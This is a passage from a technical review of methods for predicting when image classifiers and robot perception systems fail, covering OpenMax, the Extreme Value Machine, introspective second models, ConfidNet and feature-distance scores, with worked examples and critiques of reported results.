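new logit = old logit × (1 − weight × outlier probability)

In a ten-class network, the weight is 0.9 for the top class, 0.8 for the second and so on down to 0 for the tenth. Suppose the network gives an image logits of 10 for "ape", 6 for "bear" and 0 for everything else. Softmax gives "ape" a probability of 0.98. If the image is far from both class means, with outlier probabilities of 0.9 for "ape" and 1 for "bear", their logits fall to 1.9 and 1.2. The total removed, 12.9, becomes the logit of the unknown class, which gets almost all the probability. If the image is a typical ape, with outlier probabilities of 0.05 for "ape" and 0.9 for "bear", their logits fall to 9.55 and 1.68, and the unknown class gets a logit of 4.77. "Ape" then has a probability of 0.99.

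In OpenMax, an outlier among distances from a class mean is a sign of failure, whereas in the 2010 test for face recognition, an outlier among non-match scores was a sign of success. OpenMax also runs the fit over training images instead of over the classes in a single search, so it can work with few classes. But the portfolio argument no longer applies, and the method now tests whether an input is unfamiliar.

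Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network that classified about 57% of its standard test images correctly. They used 50,000 images from the 1,000 familiar classes, 15,000 from 360 classes they assumed were unseen, and 15,000 "fooling" images. Other researchers had generated the fooling images by computer to make networks classify them with near certainty, although people see nothing recognisable in them. Of the 80,000 images, OpenMax handled 3,450 more correctly than a softmax threshold at its best setting, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It beat the unmodified network by 12.3 points.

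OpenMax was particularly good at rejecting fooling images, which raise the score of one class without reproducing the usual scores of related classes. An attacker could get around this check by slightly altering a real photograph to pass for a class with a similar pattern of logits. OpenMax rejected a hammerhead photograph altered to pass for a scuba diver, but the researchers say it would miss one altered to pass for a great white shark. They did not test such attacks systematically.

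Tail size mattered here too. With tails longer than 20, OpenMax rejected more fooling images and unseen classes, but it also rejected more of the familiar images, and overall performance fell.

A later check weakens the result on unseen classes. In *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* (2021), Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues found that many of the 360 "unseen" classes overlapped with training classes under other names, such as "hatchet" and "ax". They screened the classes by computer and by hand and kept only 166. Some of the images that OpenMax was credited with rejecting may therefore have shown objects that the network was trained to recognize.

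### The Extreme Value Machine

OpenMax gives each class a single centre. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, built a classifier that models the edges of each class instead. It works on feature vectors from a network. For each training example, it finds the nearest examples of other classes and halves the distances, since a boundary between two classes might lie about halfway. It then fits a Weibull distribution to these half-distances. The chance that a new input belongs with that example is

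chance of inclusion = exp(−(distance ÷ scale)^shape)

where the scale and shape come from the fit. The score for a class is the highest chance of inclusion among its examples, and the system abstains if no class reaches a threshold.

Keeping every example would make the classifier slow, so the method discards those that a neighbour of the same class already covers with a probability of at least 0.5. The researchers call the remaining examples extreme vectors. In an ImageNet experiment with 50 classes, 16,309 of 64,817 examples remained. The classifier can add new classes later without retraining on all the old data.

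On a data set of distorted printed letters, with 15 letters in training and up to 11 more in testing, the method performed about as well as the best earlier one and stored far fewer examples. On ImageNet, it clearly beat a method that measures distances from class means.

The tail size was again hard to choose, and Rudd and colleagues concede that extreme value theory offers no principled way to do so. Their search for the best setting led to a tail of 75 on the letters (0.5% of the data) and 33,998 on ImageNet (about half). They suggest that the two sizes agree, at 0.17, when divided by the number of features and the number of classes. For the letters, though, this works only if one divides by all 26 classes. With the 15 classes used in training, the figure is 0.31.

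The statisticians Vignotto and Engelke objected on more basic grounds in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018). The Weibull result describes the maximum of a large sample, but the Extreme Value Machine fits it to the k most extreme values of a single sample. Values beyond a high threshold follow a different limiting distribution, the generalised Pareto. The same objection applies to the 2010 test on face scores, which also fits the highest scores of one search. The open-set method in *C2AE* (2019) uses the generalised Pareto distribution, but there too the main difficulty is deciding where the tail begins.

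Vignotto and Engelke regard another problem as more serious. The Extreme Value Machine uses the distances between known classes to decide how far each one extends. A class far from all the others gets a wide boundary, so the system will mistake a new class in the surrounding empty region for it. They demonstrated this in two dimensions with three known classes and an unknown class that was clearly separate but lay near an isolated known one. The Extreme Value Machine separated known from unknown with an AUROC of 0.853, while two alternatives that ignored the distances between known classes reached 0.997 and 0.999. On the printed letters, where the known classes were more informative about the unknown ones, the Extreme Value Machine remained competitive.

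Some evidence suggests that people also rely on extreme examples when they learn categories. *Extreme Value Theory for Modeling Category Decision Boundaries in Visual Recognition* (Huang, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with lines of different lengths and computer-generated faces. A Weibull fit was better at predicting how people's category boundaries moved when the training examples changed. This supports the model as an account of human categories, not as a predictor of a classifier's errors.

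### Noticing a rise in unknown inputs

A system can also use many inputs together to detect, without labels, a change in the share that come from unseen classes. Jafarzadeh and colleagues call this open-world reliability assessment. One low score means little, since even familiar images sometimes produce one, but a run of low scores is more informative.

The simplest method tracks the average top softmax score in each batch of images. A more sensitive one fits a bell curve to the batch's scores and compares it with the curve for normal operation. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

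divergence = log(s ÷ σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) ÷ 2s² − ½

Here μ and σ are the batch's mean and standard deviation, and m and s are the normal values. Suppose scores normally have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.20. If a batch's mean stays at 0.85 but its standard deviation is 0.25, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.058. The researchers adjusted the curves because scores cannot exceed 1.

In each test, the system processed 4,000 ImageNet images. Images from unseen classes made up 1% of the first half and between 2% and 25% of the second. With batches of 100, the divergence method was far better than averaging the scores at detecting the change, and it worked about equally well with softmax scores and scores from the Extreme Value Machine. The Extreme Value Machine's scores had a clear advantage only with batches of 20 or 25. When the researchers set the threshold to avoid all false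 alarms, even the best method missed the change in 5.68% of tests. They attribute the misses to unseen objects whose features overlap with those of familiar ones.

### Tests on newer networks

Engineers still use OpenMax as a baseline, for example in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025). *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) stresses that OpenMax's extra logit lowers the probabilities of all the known classes, whether or not the system abstains.

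In *COSTARR* (2025), Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, including Boult and Scheirer, conclude that in experiments neither OpenMax nor the Extreme Value Machine did much better than a good ordinary classifier. They attribute this to the use of feature vectors without the final layer's weights, which determine how much each feature counts towards each class. A method that ignores these weights loses accuracy on familiar classes, but one that uses only the logits misses unexpected features that have little weight.

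COSTARR joins the feature vector to a copy in which each feature has been multiplied by the predicted class's weight, measures how closely the result matches the average for that class, and multiplies this similarity by the rescaled top logit. For one ImageNet class, the average top logit was only slightly higher on familiar images (8.96) than on the most confidently misclassified unknown ones (8.14), but the average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37. COSTARR outperformed earlier methods across five network designs without fitting an extreme value distribution.

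*SmoothOperator* (2026) describes PostMax, the strongest earlier method in that comparison, as dividing the largest logit by the length of the feature vector, then converting the result to a probability with a fitted generalised Pareto distribution. The conversion keeps the inputs in the same order, so any improvement in ranking must come from the division. Rabinowitz and colleagues add that the division helps when unknown inputs have longer feature vectors than familiar ones, but that in some networks unknown inputs have shorter ones.

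*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, November 2026) compares OpenMax and PostMax with the top softmax score, the largest logit and GHOST, which uses bell curves instead of extreme value distributions. It tests each method with five ways of training a network. Its main measure combines how well a system classifies familiar images with how well it rejects unknown ones. On small photographs, only the largest logit improved substantially on the top softmax score, by up to 2.2 percentage points. On ImageNet with ordinary training, the methods that use the feature vector's length, which do not include OpenMax, consistently did best.

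How the network was trained made a large difference on ImageNet. PostMax achieved the biggest gain, 8.3 points, on a network with an extra output class for examples of unknown objects. When training instead pushed the feature vectors of unknown objects towards zero, PostMax could make results worse, because the feature vectors of familiar classes that resembled those objects shrank too. Van den Bergh and colleagues point out that once the features of known and unknown classes overlap, no method that works on the finished network's output can separate them.

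## Introspection with a second model that predicts failures

The early failure predictors for face recognition learned from a recogniser's match scores. A second model can instead learn from the camera images and flag new images on which the first system is likely to fail. Roboticists call this introspection. It works even with systems that produce no class scores, such as those that estimate distances.

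In the same field, "introspection" can also mean a property of a single classifier, as it does in papers by Hugo Grimmett and colleagues from 2013 and 2016. A classifier has this property if it assigns suitable confidence to any test input, as Gurău, Rao and colleagues explain in *Learn from experience* (2017). Grimmett and colleagues judged classifiers by their predictive variance, which is high when models that fit the training data disagree about an input. A classifier does well if its variance is high on the inputs it gets wrong, because the robot can then ask for help. In *IVOA* (2019), Rabiee and Biswas objected that a system's own uncertainty can reveal only some of its failures. They preferred to train a separate model on the system's failures.

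### ALERT

Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced ALERT in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* in 2014. ALERT predicts how well a vision system will do on an image without running the system. An engineer builds it in three steps:

1. Run the vision system on labelled images and record its accuracy on each.
2. Describe each image with 14 standard sets of measurements, such as its colours, textures, edge directions and overall layout.
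3. Train a support vector machine to predict the accuracy from the measurements.

The researchers used the same 14 sets of measurements for several quite different tasks:

| Task | Images | The system's own confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Label every pixel in a robot's view | Outdoor scenes, 8 labels | Spread of the label probabilities |
| Label every pixel in everyday photographs | Indoor and outdoor scenes, 20 object classes | Average score of the chosen segments |
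| Find the vanishing points of a room | 301 indoor scenes | Share of lines that fit no vanishing point |
| Estimate the camera's focal length and rotation | 519 bedrooms and living rooms | None |
| Predict how memorable a photograph is | 2,222 photographs | None |

ALERT ranked images by reliability better than chance on every task. It flagged robot images with strong shadows or bad exposure, and room photos that cut off the ceiling. But when the system it monitored had its own confidence score, that score often did better. Adding the two scores worked better than using either alone, so the image measurements carried some extra information. ALERT helped least with memorability, where the monitored system already used many of the same measurements.

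Zhang and colleagues also gave each system 1 point for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. They report that systems using ALERT's warnings to decide when not to answer scored up to seven times as many points as they did by always answering. A gain that large does not fit their description of the test, in which 65% of the images counted as correct. Always answering would then average 0.475 points per image, and perfect warnings would raise the average to 0.65, a 37% gain. A sevenfold gain would be possible if 65% of the images had counted as failures.

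One objection to using a second model is that anyone who can predict a system's errors should use that knowledge to build a better system. With two classes, a reliable error detector would supply the right answer, since one could switch to the other class whenever it detected an error. Zhang and colleagues reply that knowing that a map of thousands of pixel labels is wrong gives little information about the correct map. Some vision systems also do not learn from data, and measurements of the whole image may be hard to build into a system that works on small patches. For classifiers, they argue that ordinary training rewards correct labels but does not explicitly reward confidence scores that track errors. This argument is weaker for neural networks, because the usual training loss penalises confident mistakes.

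ALERT predicted errors better than the classifiers' own confidence did in most tests of attribute prediction. In this task, classifiers decide, for example, whether an animal has stripes or a person is wearing sunglasses, and another program uses the answers to recognise classes for which it has no training images. The attribute classifiers had to work on animals, people, scenes and objects outside their training classes. Zhang and colleagues trained ALERT on errors from one group of new classes and tested it on another. Ignoring the attributes ALERT flagged improved recognition on all four datasets. In this experiment, ALERT used the attribute classifiers' outputs instead of image measurements, so its advantage came from examples of failure on new classes, which the original classifiers never had.

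### A drone in a forest

In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry, Zeng and colleagues used a second model to keep a small drone from hitting trees. The drone navigated with a single forward-facing camera. Software compared successive frames to estimate the distance to each object, then chose among 78 possible flight paths, each five metres long.

To create training labels without annotating video by hand, the researchers flew the drone with an additional stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views. They treated its measurements as the truth about which paths were clear. Each image's label was the share of paths that the single-camera system had judged correctly. For example, if it was right about 60 of 78 paths, the label would be 0.77.

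The second model had two networks with the same layout as AlexNet. One received the current frame, and the other the optical flow, which records how each part of the picture has moved between frames. A further layer combined their outputs into a feature vector, which a support vector machine turned into a score between 0 and 1. A higher score meant the system was more likely to fail on that image. Because the forest dataset was fairly small, the researchers first trained the frame network on ImageNet and the motion network on about 20,000 videos of human actions.

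They collected 60,000 forest images and used 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. They kept each continuous stretch of video in one set, since a random split would have put nearly identical frames in both.

In flight, a score above 0.5 triggered an emergency manoeuvre. The drone moved sideways, up or down for three seconds without rotating, until the score improved, and then resumed normal flight. The researchers chose these movements because rotation and bad exposure were known to cause errors in the distance estimates, and a new position might provide a better picture.

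At 1.5 metres per second, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to intervene. It did significantly better than the same system without the second model, especially where the trees were dense. During one flight, the alarm went off for overexposed frames, sharp rotations and open ground, which the drone had not seen before. The researchers had no stereo measurements during these flights, so they could not check how many alarms were justified. The comparison also changed both the alarm and the manoeuvres, so it does not show how the drone would have done with the same manoeuvres and a different alarm.

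Daftry and colleagues claim that raw sensor data predicts failure better than the system's own uncertainty does. They tested this on recorded images by discarding the images with the worst scores and measuring the distance errors on the rest. The second model did better than the system's estimate of its variance, and it also did better with two other distance estimators. For the least accurate of these, the system's own confidence was close to useless.

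Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite for most tasks that allowed a comparison. The second model's advantage seems to depend on how well the first system's own score predicts failures, and an image classifier's top softmax score usually predicts them much better than chance. The drone result is therefore weak evidence about classifiers. The training images came from several locations, in summer and winter, but all the reported flights were in forest, with a light tether on the drone.

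### Learning from a better sensor

Daftry and colleagues used the stereo camera to collect thousands of labelled failures with little effort. In *IVOA*, Rabiee and Biswas developed this approach for wheeled robots. They fitted one robot with a Kinect depth sensor and compared the sensor's readings with the obstacles detected by the ordinary cameras. The resulting model could then be used across a fleet, with no need to buy a depth sensor for every robot.

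Their model examines small patches of the image, so it can predict where a failure is likely as well as whether one is. For each patch, it estimates the probability of four outcomes: the cameras correctly detect an obstacle, correctly detect clear ground, miss an obstacle, or detect one that is not there. A missed obstacle can cause a crash, while a false one may only cause a detour. The training and test data came from 1.4 kilometres of driving and included about six million patches.

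The second model can be wrong too, so the researchers estimated its uncertainty by dropout sampling, with 20 runs per patch. When they kept only the 70% of patches with the lowest uncertainty, the model's average accuracy across the four outcomes rose by about six points to over 96%. Reflections and the dark strips at the bottom of walls were among the common causes of error the model identified. The researchers only evaluated the model's predictions and did not yet use them to steer the robot.

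In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) added a second model to a system that tracks visual landmarks to estimate a robot's position while building a map. The model predicted which landmarks were unreliable, such as those on the robot's own moving shadow, and the system gave them less weight. The training labels came from consistency over time. Once the robot had seen a landmark from several positions, it could estimate the errors in its earlier observations. The researchers used a laser scanner to confirm that the robot's estimated movements were accurate enough for this.

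In tests on a university campus, the average distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 metres. The original system never lost track on KITTI, a standard set of driving videos, so warnings had little to improve there, and the average position error stayed at 0.77%.

Gurău and colleagues used a self-driving car's past performance at the same place. They recorded whether a pedestrian detector was right or wrong each time the car passed a location, and used the record to estimate its chance of success there. Before any observations, every success rate from 0 to 1 counts as equally likely. After k successes in n observations, the estimate follows a beta distribution:

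success rate ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

With eight successes in ten, the mean of this distribution is 0.75, and there is a 3% chance that the true success rate is below 0.5. If a rate below 0.5 counts as failing, the car should hand control to its driver when wrongly staying in control would be more than about 30 times as bad as an unnecessary handover.

In 60 kilometres of city driving, this method led to fewer wrong decisions about when to offer autonomous driving. It can warn a driver before the trip begins, which matters because drivers can take up to 15 seconds to resume control and 40 to stabilise the car. It has no useful record for a new street. A record from sunny days may also be misleading in snow, so a second version gave weight only to past visits when the place looked similar.

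### Predictors attached to classifiers

A better sensor is rarely available to check an image classifier, but the labels on its training images can be used instead. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposed ConfidNet, which uses these labels to train a second network on the classifier's feature vectors.

The second model is trained to predict the true-class probability, which is the softmax probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class. If the classifier gives a photograph of an ape 0.9 for "bear" and 0.1 for "ape", its top softmax score is high even though its answer is wrong, but the true-class probability is low. The classifier's prediction is always right if the true-class probability is above 0.5, and always wrong if it is below 1 divided by the number of classes. Between these values, the prediction can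 be right or wrong.

The true-class probability would be an excellent confidence score, but nobody can compute it for a new image without knowing the right answer. ConfidNet learns to estimate it by minimising the average squared error:

loss = average of (estimated true-class probability − actual true-class probability)²

The classifier's weights and its answers stay the same. In the published experiments, ConfidNet detected errors somewhat better than the top softmax score.

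DeVries and Taylor built the predictor into the classifier in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018). Their network has an extra branch that outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, a low c mixes some of the correct answer into the prediction, at a price:

adjusted probability = c × predicted probability + (1 − c) × correct answer

loss = −log(adjusted probability of the true class) − λ log c

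The correct answer is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and λ sets the penalty for help. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.2. The loss is 1.61 when c is 1. Lowering c to 0.5 raises the adjusted probability to 0.6 and reduces the loss to 0.86. If the network had given the true class 0.95, the same change in c would raise the loss from 0.05 to 0.37. Training therefore pushes c down on difficult images and up on easy ones.

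DeVries and Taylor adjusted λ during training so that the network used the correct answer sometimes but not always. They also withheld the correct answer about half the time, so that the network still had to learn difficult cases. After training, there is no correct answer to mix in, and c serves as the confidence score. They designed the method mainly to detect unfamiliar inputs.

The Trust Score needs no second network. Jiang, Kim and colleagues proposed it in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018). It compares a new input's distances from the training examples of different classes:

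trust score = distance to the nearest other class ÷ distance to the predicted class

Suppose a classifier outputs "ape" for an image whose feature vector is 2 units from the nearest ape and 6 from the nearest bear. The score is the second distance divided by the first, or 3, which supports the answer. If the distances were 5 and 4, the image would be closer to the bears and the score would be 0.8. The method first removes training examples in sparsely populated regions, because a single mislabelled bear among the apes could distort many scores.

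Jiang and colleagues found that the score worked well on low- and medium-dimensional data, but offered little or no advantage on harder image datasets. Because the score is a ratio, it also ignores absolute distances. An image 100 units from the apes and 110 from the bears gets the same score as one at distances of 10 and 11, although the first may show neither animal.

### Too few errors to learn from

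A model that predicts failures needs examples of failure, but a good classifier makes very few errors on its training images. If a network gets 99.9% of 50,000 training images right, it makes only 50 errors. Those errors may also differ from the ones it makes on new images. Some will be on images with wrong labels, while errors on new images often occur because the network memorised its training images instead of learning something more general.

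ConfidNet's target only partly solves this problem. It gives the second network a number to learn from each image, not just a right-or-wrong label. But when the classifier is right, the true-class probability is the same as its top softmax score, so on 49,950 of those 50,000 images ConfidNet is learning to reproduce a number the classifier already provides. It can learn where that score is misleading only from the 50 images the classifier gets wrong.

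Held-out images show the classifier's mistakes more realistically, but fewer of these images are available. A classifier with 95% accuracy would make about 250 errors on 5,000 held-out images. Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on held-out images and found that it generally performed worse, especially on small datasets. Because the classifier was accurate and the held-out set was small, it made no more errors there than on the training set. DeVries and Taylor instead altered their training images more aggressively so that the network kept making mistakes on them, but these mistakes may differ from those the classifier will make in use.

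A second model can learn to predict a robot's failures more easily than an image classifier's. Rabiee and Biswas (2023) point out that the model can learn from small errors, which are far more common than crashes. For example, a landmark on a moving shadow usually does no harm because the robot has plenty of others. After many such examples, the second model can recognise the danger when most of the landmarks are on the shadow. An image classifier's mistakes on single photographs do not add up to a larger failure in this way, although the true-class probability does distinguish near misses from easy cases.

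A second model may also share the first one's weaknesses, because it is also learned, often from the same data. When conditions change, it may fail to recognise new kinds of error. Rabiee and Biswas reply that the second model has an easier task. For example, one network may be unable to judge distances in a dark image, while another can easily learn that the image is too dark. This is a good reply for images that lack information, but it does not help when a clear image shows something absent from both models' training data.

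They tested the problem with a neural network that estimates distances from stereo images. In a simulator, they trained it and a second model in one city environment, then tested both there and in a different neighbourhood. They compared the second model with an ensemble of three networks and with dropout sampling. The F1 score below combines the share of warnings that were justified with the share of failures caught, and higher is better:

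| Method | F1, same city | F1, new neighbourhood | Time per input | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 0.687 | 0.652 | 17 ms | 17 MB |
| Ensemble | 0.720 | 0.720 | 245 ms | 222 MB |
| Dropout sampling | 0.626 | 0.672 | 245 ms | 222 MB |

The second model lost some accuracy in the new neighbourhood, while the ensemble did not. But the second model gave the best probabilities in both places by the researchers' likelihood measure, and it was about 15 times faster, which may be reason enough to use it on a small robot.

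Rabiee and Biswas handle changing conditions mainly by continuing to collect labels wherever the robot works and retraining the second model on them. This requires a source of labels while the robot is operating, such as a better sensor or a later and clearer view. For a classifier that sorts medical images, the correct label may not be available until a biopsy. Without new labels, the problem remains. In a large comparison, Jaeger and colleagues found that neither ConfidNet nor the DeVries and Taylor branch consistently beat the top softmax score across different kinds of failure.

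### Signals from inside the network

Some recent detectors look for signs of failure in the classifier's inner layers. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, work around the shortage of errors to train on by learning what correct predictions look like. Their method, MACS, compresses each layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes) and groups similar ones into clusters. It then counts how often each class occurs in each cluster. For a new image, these counts give a rough guess at the class from every layer. MACS compares the sequence of guesses with the usual sequence for the predicted class. If the classifier outputs "ape" but its middle layers resemble those for bears, the confidence score is low.

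The researchers tested MACS on CIFAR-100 with VGG16, an older design, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives AUROCs. For the last four rows, the detector had to separate familiar images from unfamiliar or deliberately altered ones:

| What the score had to detect | VGG16: softmax | VGG16: MACS | ViT-B/16: softmax | ViT-B/16: MACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
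| Ordinary errors | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Photographs of scenes | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| House numbers | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Images altered by the BIM attack | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Images altered by the PGD attack | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

The top softmax score ranked ordinary errors better than MACS did on both networks. MACS did slightly better when the threshold was set to accept 95% of correct predictions, accepting 63% of VGG16's errors compared with 65% for softmax. It helped far more against the two attacks, which change an image slightly to make the network confidently wrong. These attacks make a score based only on the output misleading, but the inner layers still show some of the disagreement.

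Another detector in the same study learned from the errors VGG16 made on its own training images. Its AUROC for detecting new errors was only 0.61 for VGG16 and 0.56 for ViT-B/16. The shortage of training errors may not be the only reason for these low scores, because the detector's designers built it to find attacks and unfamiliar images.

Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) report much higher AUROCs in *ESupNNet*, from 0.96 to 0.99 on five classifiers. They train a small network to recognise unusual patterns in the logits. In one example, a damaged digit classifier classified a five as a seven. For real sevens, "six" normally has the lowest logit, but here it had one of the highest. The small network caught 91% to 95% of errors and wrongly flagged 3% to 12% of correct predictions, and it added about 1% or less to the number of weights.

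The researchers study computers in space, where radiation can flip single bits in memory. To simulate this, they caused these errors by changing bits in the classifier's weights, and used only images that the undamaged classifier got right. This method can produce as many failures as needed, which solves the shortage of examples. But a damaged network may produce patterns of logits that an undamaged one never would. If an undamaged network confuses two similar animals, it may produce a normal pattern for the wrong one. High scores on this test therefore do not show that logit patterns can reveal everyday mistakes.

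In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (July 2026), Arunan claims a large improvement on ordinary errors. The method treats the activations at five points in a 50-layer network as signals and measures how quickly they vary at different scales. A second network learns to predict errors from these measurements. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC averaged 79.0% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. The runs scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, so one of them did no better than chance.

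The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also thin. Arunan argues that the frequencies in the activations change more from layer to layer when the network is wrong. The average change was 1.9% greater for errors, or 0.16 standard deviations. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, that measure alone would give an AUROC of about 0.55. Removing the frequency measurements from the second network raised its result from 90.9% to 95.8%, although Arunan cautions that the two versions trained for different lengths of time.

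Arunan trained and tested the second network on mistakes from the validation images, but described no split between training and test images. If the same images were used for both, the second network could have memorised which ones the classifier got wrong.

The most serious doubt is about the comparison with baselines. Arunan reports an AUROC of 50.5% for the top softmax score, barely better than random ranking, and between 32.7% and 55.7% for six other standard methods. But Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 93% for the top softmax score on the same dataset, using a classifier about as accurate as Arunan's, which was 94% accurate. Capelli and colleagues measured 87% and 90% on CIFAR-100, which is harder. When a well-tested baseline performs at chance, the most likely explanation is an error in the experiment, such as scores matched to the wrong images, and this could also affect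 the new method's results. The claimed gain of 25 to 30 points also depends entirely on the low baseline. Against a baseline of 93%, the new method's average result would be 14 points worse, and its best run would be only three points better.

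## Checking whether the input is unfamiliar

A familiarity test compares each new input with the training data, and the system abstains if the difference is too large, whatever class the network has chosen. This test needs no record of the classifier's past failures. A model trained on those failures may fail to flag a new kind of input.

The case for such a test starts from what a softmax output estimates. An output of 0.98 for "ape" is, at best, the probability that a photograph shows an ape if it shows one of the known classes. The chance that the answer is right also depends on whether that condition holds:

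chance of being right = chance that the input is from a known class × chance of being right if it is

A softmax output estimates the chance that the predicted class is right, assuming the input belongs to one of the classes the classifier was trained on. If only half the images that look like a given input show a known class, an output of 0.98 corresponds to a 49% chance of being right.

### Certainty far from the training data

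Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common kind of network becomes more certain as its inputs become less familiar.

A linear classifier shows why. Suppose it sorts apes from bears using one measurement, x, with a logit of x for "ape" and −x for "bear". Then

probability of "ape" = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2x))

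This is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.98 at x = 2. If all the training examples lie between −3 and 3, the classifier has no evidence about an input at x = 10. Yet its output there is only about two billionths below 1.

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. The proof takes an input and multiplies it by an ever larger number:

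1. The regions are convex, so a straight line cannot leave one and come back. Since there are finitely many, the scaled input eventually enters a region and stays there.
2. Inside that region, each logit changes at a constant rate as the input grows.
3. The logit with the highest rate pulls away from the others without limit, so the top softmax score approaches 1.

The result holds in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the final region. Hein and colleagues consider identical slopes hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling does not prevent the problem. At a temperature of 10, the linear classifier is as certain at x = 100 as it is at x = 10 without scaling.

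The researchers also multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Real images have a limited range of brightness, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But when the researchers clipped the multiplied values to that range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. This is strong evidence against trusting softmax scores on extreme inputs, but weaker evidence against trusting them on a photograph of a meerkat, which was not made by multiplying another image's pixel values.

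Whether a network is overconfident far from its training data depends on its design. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on distances to the training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to an ordinary network. In a ReLU network, this class provably dominates the original ones far from the training data.

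### Scores from the logits

A simpler remedy is to use the largest logit itself as the score. The pairs 4, 2 and −4, −6 have identical softmax outputs, but their largest logits are 4 and −4. The energy score also preserves this difference:

energy score = log(sum of exp(logit) over all classes)

It is 4.13 for the first pair and −3.87 for the second. Many papers define energy as the negative of this number, so that a high energy indicates an unfamiliar input. The two scores have a simple relation to softmax:

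log(top softmax score) = largest logit − energy score

The largest logit and the energy score usually rise and fall together, and the top softmax score depends only on the difference between them. Both logit scores can still fail on inputs far from the training data. In the linear example, they are higher at x = 10 than on any training input.

### Scores from the feature vector

Other scores measure how far an input's feature vector lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance takes the average feature vector of each class and measures the distance to it in units of normal variation:

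distance² = (feature vector − class mean)ᵀ × inverse covariance × (feature vector − class mean)

The covariance records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula reduces to the sum of (difference ÷ standard deviation)² over the features. The system uses the distance to the nearest class mean.

A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of each class. The system stores the training images' feature vectors and measures the distance from the new input to the k-th closest one. Using the k-th closest instead of the closest limits the influence of a single odd training image. Storing the vectors can take a lot of memory, since a dataset like ImageNet has 1.2 million training images.

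A third approach looks for variation that the training images lack. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which their feature vectors vary most. The residual is the part of a new vector that lies outside those directions:

residual = (feature vector − centre) − projection onto the main directions

Virtual-logit matching, or ViM, multiplies the residual's length by a constant c and treats the result as the logit of an extra class. It sets c so that this extra logit equals the largest ordinary logit on average over the training data. The score is the extra class's probability:

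ViM score = exp(c × residual length) ÷ (exp(c × residual length) + sum of exp(logit))

A small example shows how the scores differ. Suppose a network represents each image by two features. Its training set has four apes, at (1, 0), (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5) and (3, 0), and four bears at the mirror-image positions, with negative first features. The logit for "ape" is the first feature, and the logit for "bear" is its negative, so the classifier ignores the second feature. Three new images arrive:

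| Score | Ordinary ape (2.5, 0) | Distant input (3, 4) | Ambiguous input (0.2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax score | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.60 |
| Largest logit | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Energy score | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.7 | 11.4 | 2.5 |
| Distance to second-nearest example | 0.7 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Residual length | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |

All three scores based on logits make the distant input look safer than the ordinary ape, but the distance scores show that it is unfamiliar. Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 0.5 and the second a variance of 0.125, so the distant input's squared Mahalanobis distance is 1² ÷ 0.5 + 4² ÷ 0.125, or 130. For ViM, the average largest logit is 2 and the average residual length is 0.25, so c is 8. This gives the distant input an extra logit of 32, compared with its "ape" logit of 3, and a ViM score of almost 1. The ordinary ape's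 ViM score is 0.08.

The ambiguous image gets moderate distances and no residual, even though the classifier's answer is little better than a coin toss. Shin and Kim (2026) report in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that feature-space scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs are consistently worse than the top softmax score at catching ordinary errors.

### Training on examples of other data

The scores above work on a finished network. Outlier exposure changes the training instead. An engineer collects images from outside the known classes and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them:

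loss = ordinary loss on training images + λ × average loss on outliers

The loss on an outlier is the average of −log(probability) over all the classes. With two classes, it is 0.69 if the network outputs 0.5 for each and 1.97 if it outputs 0.98 and 0.02. The number λ sets how much weight the outliers get.

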